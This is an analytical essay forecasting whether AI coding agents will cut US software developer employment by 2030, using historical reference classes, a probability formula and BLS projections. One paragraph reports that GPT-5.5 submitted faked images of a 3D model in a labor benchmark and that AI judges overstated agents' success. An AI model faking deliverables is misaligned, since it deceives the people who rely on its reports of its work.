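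According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary of the argument, deciding what to build requires knowledge of users, the company's priorities and, increasingly, the law, and somebody must be accountable for what the company delivers. To do either job well, people need a deep understanding of the software and the business, which takes time to acquire.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with *Today Was a Good Day*, a 2019 study of about 6,000 developers at Microsoft. On a typical day, the developers spent 15 per cent of their time writing or reading code, 14 per cent debugging, 8 per cent testing small parts of the program and 2 per cent documenting their work. If agents cut all of that time to zero, 61 per cent of the hours would remain. Demand would then have to grow by only 64 per cent to keep everyone employed, much less than it grew between 2003 and 2025.

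The argument fits the evidence so far, since slower reviews cancelled most of firms' gains from faster coding. But it depends on the remaining 61 per cent staying roughly the same, and there are three reasons to doubt that.

One difference is that plentiful code can replace some of the deciding. A team that can't agree which of three designs customers would prefer might hold meetings for a month. If code takes almost no effort to write, the team can build all three and see which one people use. The gain in output depends heavily on how much code can replace other work. In an earlier note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) considers what eight times as much code would do for someone who used to spend half their time coding. Under a standard economic model in which code can partly replace other work, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If code can't replace any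 other work, coding eight times as fast raises output by a factor of only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, and even unlimited coding speed could at most double their original output.

Agents are also starting to do some of the work of delivering software. They can already audit an application for security flaws in about 40 minutes. *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), an essay forecasting the next ten years of the software industry, rates agents as mediocre at reviewing, testing and deploying, but finds no structural reason why they can't learn. It predicts that finding out what people want will remain a human job.

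Agents still find it hard to check other agents' work. 新智元 reports that when the Remote Labor Index's organisers tried AI judges, the judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model itself could tell that they were fake.

Finally, being accountable for work doesn't necessarily take many hours. A finance director is responsible for the payroll without recalculating anyone's overtime. Companies will probably always have someone responsible for their software, but one person might be responsible for programs that used to occupy a hundred people.

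So the argument gives good reason to think human hours won't reach zero soon, but it is less convincing about how many will remain. Even a small share may be enough to protect jobs if demand for software is strong. In the example above, one hour in every hundred still left almost twice as much human work as before. But if people soon have all the software they want, even keeping half the hours might not protect jobs.

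Narayanan (2026), who supports the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks the past is a good guide to AI's effects unless something like recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself, and so getting better at improving itself) breaks the pattern. He doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work, because companies still have to find uses for a new technology and reorganise around it. METR's assessment, published four months later, makes his exception more pressing, although it concerns well-specified tasks at one company and doesn't show that other companies will reorganise any faster.

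### Is it only a difference of degree?

In the blog post *Spreadsheets were the original agentic coding*, ddrake defends the comparison differently, using the example of Lisa, a hospital worker who knows which billing codes each insurer accepts but can't program. An agent could write her a small program that formats the codes, and change it when an insurer changes its rules. The blogger argues that spreadsheets did much the same for accountants 40 years earlier. Lisa's program might have bugs, but so do billions of spreadsheets, and few people would want to give up spreadsheets.

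The post anticipates the objection that agents are different in kind, because they can make any program and it is harder to be confident that the result is safe. It replies that people have often mistaken differences of degree for differences in kind. They thought that chess needed something uniquely human, and when a computer succeeded at it, they said the same of Go, and then of conversation.

That is a reasonable warning about drawing sharp lines, but it doesn't make the forecast reliable. In the example of the 100-hour program, needing 0.1 human hours instead of 50 is only a difference of degree, yet it turns a rise in total human work into a large fall. The history of chess and Go also undermines the main reason for expecting jobs to survive, which is that deciding and delivering will resist automation. If people were repeatedly wrong about what computers would never do, they may also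 be wrong about this.

ddrake is more persuasive about errors and about who makes software. Most of what people like Lisa build will be small and slightly faulty, as most spreadsheets were, and they will probably be glad to have it. The post also passes on a prediction by the programmer Steve Yegge, who expected companies to need more junior engineers to review all the code that amateurs produce with AI. So far, companies have hired fewer.

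### Other reference classes

Agents differ so much from the earlier tools that other comparisons are worth trying. Three possibilities are telephone operators, offshore outsourcing and compilers, which resemble agents in other ways.

Telephone operators connected calls by hand until automatic exchanges let callers dial for themselves. People made more calls, but a dialled call took none of an operator's time, so the extra demand created almost no work for operators. The formula predicts this when human hours per unit reach zero, and it is why Autor and Thompson left operators out of one of their tests.

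Outsourcing resembles using agents because the customer hands over a goal. From the 1990s, many American companies sent programming to cheaper teams abroad, especially in India. Somebody at home still had to write a specification and check the result, and misunderstandings were common because the team abroad didn't know the business. Outsourcing may be one reason why the number of Americans with the title "computer programmer" has fallen since about 2000. But it mainly moved human work to another country rather than eliminating it. The number of trained programmers abroad also limited outsourcing, and their pay rose with demand, whereas a company that wants more agents only has to pay for more computing.

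Compilers took over translating programs into machine instructions, which programmers once did by hand, and hardly anyone now reads those instructions. Programmers also used compilers to write better compilers. The number of programmers grew enormously, because people still had to work out every step of a program before a compiler could translate it. The unread code was rarely a problem, since compilers follow fixed rules and programmers have tested the common compilers for decades, but agents are much less predictable.

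| Reference class | Software jobs | Errors | Who makes software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Most disappear, even as demand grows | Mostly the customer's own, like dialling a wrong number | Customers, for themselves |
| Offshore outsourcing | Fewer routine coding jobs, more specifying and checking | More misunderstandings about what the customer wanted | Specialists, from the customer's description |
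| Compilers | Many more | Fewer, and people stop reading the code | Mainly professionals, but many more of them |

Job outcomes differ so much across the three classes that averaging them would be pointless. Telephone operators are also a questionable choice, because people remember them for losing their jobs. The difference between the cases is how much human work each unit still needed, which already varies among the programs that agents write.

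The clerk's payslip program is like a dialled call, because no professional spends time on it. But the firm would never have hired a developer to write it, so nobody lost a job. Large shared systems are still more like outsourced work, with professionals who write the specifications and check the results. The jobs at most immediate risk are probably those building mid-sized systems, such as a booking system for a small chain of clinics. The owner used to pay a developer for it, but it is simple enough for a manager to describe in a morning and test in an afternoon.

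## What would a forecast from these cases look like in numbers?

Judging from the earlier waves alone, there is perhaps a 15 per cent chance that US employment of software developers in 2030 will be more than 10 per cent below its 2025 level. Allowing for the possibility that agents don't behave like earlier tools raises the chance to about 33 per cent, with a range of 24 to 47 per cent depending on how likely one thinks that possibility is.

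All the input probabilities in this forecast are illustrative. Other people could reasonably choose different ones, and the calculation shows which of their disagreements matter.

### Settling the question

The best source is the yearly survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counted 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025. The answer is yes if the figure for May 2030 is below 1,519,101, which is ten per cent less. According to the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*, new figures normally come out the following March or April, so the answer should be known by spring 2031.

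The answer depends heavily on the choice of occupation. Rogelberg (2025), in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*, reported that the number of people the government classes as computer programmers had reached its lowest level since 1980. In the employer survey, that number fell 16 per cent, from 109,870 in May 2024 to 92,230 in May 2025. The answer to the same question about programmers could have been yes within a year, even if many had only changed their job title. A safer version of the question counts both occupations together, with a threshold of about 1.60 million.

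The survey also reflects sudden changes slowly. Each year's figures combine six rounds of data collected over three years, assuming that the mix of occupations in each industry changes slowly. If a fifth of developers lost their jobs at the start of 2029, only three of the six rounds behind the May 2030 figure would include the loss, and the published fall would be about 10 per cent instead of 20. The 2025 figure has the same problem, since its earliest round dates from November 2022.

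The survey leaves out the self-employed, so a developer who is laid off and becomes a freelancer counts as a lost job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also changed its classification of occupations and its estimation method since 2019. Forecasters should agree in advance what to do if either changes again before 2030. They could use the official conversion between old and new categories, or cancel the question if there isn't one.

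### The formula

Let *b* be the chance of a break with the earlier waves. Here a break means that by 2030 agents do most of the work on ordinary commercial software by themselves, instead of helping people to do it faster. The forecast is then

P = (1 − *b*) × P(class) + *b* × P(break)

P(class) is the chance of the fall in employment if agents behave like the earlier tools, and P(break) is the chance if they don't. With 15 per cent for P(class), 60 per cent for P(break) and 0.4 for *b*, the result is

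0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 60% = 9% + 24% = 33%

The 15 per cent is close to the 17 per cent that the rule of succession gives after four waves without a cut in programmer employment. A fall of more than 10 per cent in five years is less likely than a cut of any size, which is a reason to go below 17 per cent. There are also two reasons to go higher: a recession could cause such a fall, and the four waves were not independent.

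The 60 per cent reflects how easily employment could fall without mass layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 106,100 openings a year. About 18,500 come from growth. The other 87,600 come from people retiring or changing occupation, who make up about 4.4 per cent of the workforce each year. If employers replaced only half of those who leave, employment would be about 10 per cent lower after five years.

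However, a break would not guarantee that, because growing demand for software could protect jobs for several years. Companies also take time to reorganise, and any fall would show up late in the survey.

The value of *b* has the weakest support. Agents' success rate on whole freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41 per cent in 13 months, which suggests a high value, but firms that adopted agents had not finished significantly more work by March 2026, which suggests a lower one. The figure of 0.4 is a judgement, because it can't be calculated from these two facts.

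### Which input matters most

With the other two inputs fixed, the formula simplifies to 15% + 45% × *b*. Each increase of 0.1 in *b* adds 4.5 percentage points to the forecast. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Range | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| P(class) | 7% to 28% | 28% to 41% |
| P(break) | 40% to 80% | 25% to 41% |
| *b* | 0.2 to 0.7 | 24% to 47% |

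The range for P(class) comes from using different priors and from allowing for the connections between the waves. The other two ranges are judgements.

The value of *b* matters most because people disagree about it so widely. Raising P(class) by 10 percentage points adds 6 points to the forecast, slightly more than an equivalent increase in *b* would. But few people who accept the reference class would put P(class) above 30 per cent, while informed people's estimates of *b* range from almost 0 to almost 1.

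### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, covers 2025 to 2035. The table gives its figures for the occupations that matter most here. These totals include the self-employed, so they are slightly higher than those in the employer survey.

| Occupation | 2025 | 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10.2% |
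| Computer programmers | 110,800 | 102,700 | −7.3% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | 134,300 | −15.9% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,595,200 | 1,674,600 | +5.0% |
| All occupations | 170.3m | 176.2m | +3.5% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections look like a continuation of the earlier waves, with losses in routine jobs and gains in expert ones. Its *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* attributes the expected loss of clerk jobs to software that lets fewer people do the same amount of work. For developers, the Bureau expects strong demand for new software in AI, robotics, security and internet-connected products. In effect, it treats demand for bookkeeping as limited and demand for software as still growing.

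The Bureau projects historical relationships forward and assumes that technology will progress about as fast as before. It acknowledges that if technology advanced much more rapidly, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It could assume faster productivity growth, but if every industry gained equally, the projected number of jobs would stay the same, because the Bureau also assumes full employment. It has no data on which industries would gain more than others, and considers any adjustment highly speculative.

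It therefore presents its figures as a scenario, not a forecast. The Bureau assumes that a break won't happen, rather than concluding this from evidence, so it sets *b* to 0 in the formula, which gives 15 per cent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections offer a check on the 15 per cent. They give a figure only for the final year, according to the bureau's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, but steady growth would put the number of developers in 2030 about 5 per cent above its 2025 level. If the true number follows a bell curve around that figure, the chance of a fall of more than 10 per cent is about 7 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and about 16 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points. So the 15 per cent already allows for quite large errors in the projection.

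The Bureau has become less optimistic about developers in each of its last two editions:

| Projection | Growth in developers | Number in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | 1,995,700 |
| 2024–34 | +15.8% | 1,961,400 |
| 2025–35 | +10.2% | 1,892,600 |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025). The second combines the growth rate in the Bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) with the employment level in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The Bureau now projects fewer developers for 2035 than it previously projected for 2033. When it made the latest cut to its developer projection, it raised projected growth in all jobs from 3.1 to 3.5 per cent, so a gloomier view of the whole economy can't explain the cut.

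### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a research group, starts its forecasts of AI progress from what AI systems can do. One of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted forecasters to stop using the phrase "outside view".

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, although the group is calling for such a slowdown.

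Their main evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's own contribution has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
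- Extending the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI can automate gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report gives mid-2028.
- Using only those runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7 gives a median of February 2027.

The results agree fairly well, but much of the evidence comes from a single company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Such a large surprise could mean that either the model or the new estimate is wrong. The group looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

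The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted in the group's best-known scenario, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. Other forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR's report, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that many sceptics remain.

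### What each forecast implies for *b*

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI's abilities, so its forecasts have to be converted into a value for *b*. AI that could automate all white-collar work would almost certainly count as a break. The chance that it arrives before 2028 therefore puts *b* at 0.35 to 0.65 at least, and the two years after that should raise it further. A value of 0.8 for 2030 seems fair, or somewhat less for anyone who expects governments or companies to slow development.

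| Source | Implied *b* | Chance of the fall in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0, by assumption | 15% |
| Lifland and colleagues, before 2028 only | 0.35 to 0.65 | 31% to 44% |
| Lifland and colleagues, extended to 2030 | About 0.8 | 51% |

Someone who gave equal weight to the first and last rows would use 0.4 for *b* and arrive at 33 per cent.

Anyone who accepts the group's forecast should probably also raise P(break), because AI that can do all white-collar work is a more extreme break than the formula requires. If *b* is 0.8 and P(break) is 80 per cent, the chance of the fall is 67 per cent.

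It would still be some way from certain, because a company that could replace people might not do so. The group defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. But a company with such an AI wouldn't have to choose between them, and could keep all its engineers as long as they added more than they cost.

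### Error rates and who writes code

The same formula works for the other two outcomes. For error rates, one measurable question is whether more than half of AI-written web applications will have a confirmed security flaw in 2030. Researchers could answer this by repeating the 2026 audit by Deng and colleagues on 200 applications picked at random from those online. The 2026 audit found flaws in 91 per cent of its sample.

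The earlier waves suggest perhaps a 90 per cent chance that the answer is yes. Audits kept finding errors in most spreadsheets decades after VisiCalc, even when companies had strong reasons to control them. If agents break with this pattern, they may routinely find and repair flaws without anyone asking, so 40 per cent seems more reasonable.

Flaws would have to become much rarer for the share of applications with at least one to fall below half. The 200 applications averaged 5.9 flaws each, but the flaws were unevenly spread. A negative binomial distribution, a standard way to describe clustered counts, fits both the average and the share with no flaws. If flaws stayed that clustered, the average would have to fall by 85 per cent, to about 0.9 per application. If applications also doubled in length, flaws per line would have to fall by 93 per cent.

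To forecast who will write code, we could predict whether more than 20 per cent of American workers will say in 2030 that they made or changed a program at work in the past month, including by instructing an AI tool. In 2003, 9 per cent said they did programming. Twenty per cent would be about 35 million people, compared with about 2.1 million professional developers, programmers, testers and web developers in 2025.

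Based on the earlier waves, the chance is perhaps 30 per cent, because most people ended up using what a colleague had made. If AI coding agents break that pattern, the chance might rise to 70 per cent. It could hardly be much higher, since people may ask AI to do a task directly without making a program. Somebody would also have to run the survey, and its wording would matter as much as it did for the forecast of 55 million.

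| Question for 2030 | P(class) | P(break) | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.4 | *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers more than 10% below 2025 | 15% | 60% | 24% | 33% | 47% |
| More than half of AI-written web applications have a security flaw | 90% | 40% | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| More than 20% of workers make or change programs | 30% | 70% | 38% | 46% | 58% |

### What should change *b*

New evidence should change *b* according to how much more likely that evidence is if there is a break. The simplest way to calculate this is with odds, where a *b* of 0.4 is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67:

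new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence with a break ÷ chance without one)

Suppose firms' records show human hours per finished change falling by half, and this result is three times as likely with a break as without one. The odds of a break then rise to 2 to 1, so *b* becomes about 0.67 and the chance of the fall in employment becomes 45 per cent.

By contrast, suppose developer employment reaches another record in 2027. Hiring falls long before total employment does, so a record would be likely even with a break. If its chance is 80 per cent with a break and 95 per cent without one, *b* drops only to 0.36 and the forecast to 31 per cent.

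The table lists the observations that seem most useful. The thresholds are judgements.

| Observation | Raises *b* | Lowers *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per finished change | Fall by half or more | Stay close to today's level |
| Employment of experienced developers | Falls while firms finish more software | Rises along with finished software |
| Time spent reviewing agents' code | Falls without more faults getting through | Stays the same or grows |
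| Agents' success on whole projects | Passes 90%, including work with clients and servers | Levels off well below that |
| Speed-up of engineers at AI companies | Keeps doubling | Levels off |

Human hours per finished change is the best of these, because it directly measures whether agents are replacing people's work. It must count all the hours, including planning and review, or it will only show that people type less.

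Employment of experienced developers is a better sign of whether AI coding agents are breaking from the pattern of earlier tools than employment of beginners is. Routine jobs became scarcer in the earlier waves too, so the number of junior jobs would probably fall whether or not the pattern holds.

The last row comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) look for a better measure than METR's time horizons. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's engineers, so they prefer to track how much faster AI makes the engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means no help, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers now work three times as fast with AI, the remainder is 2. After one doubling it would be 4, and they would work five times as fast. These estimates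 often rely on staff's own reports, which may be too optimistic.

They also use AI companies' revenue, but it is less useful for estimating *b* because customers would pay more for agents whether the agents replaced developers or only helped them.

Firms' own records could show a break within months, but the official count will take years to show one. The May 2026 count, for example, will still include three rounds of data collected in 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents.
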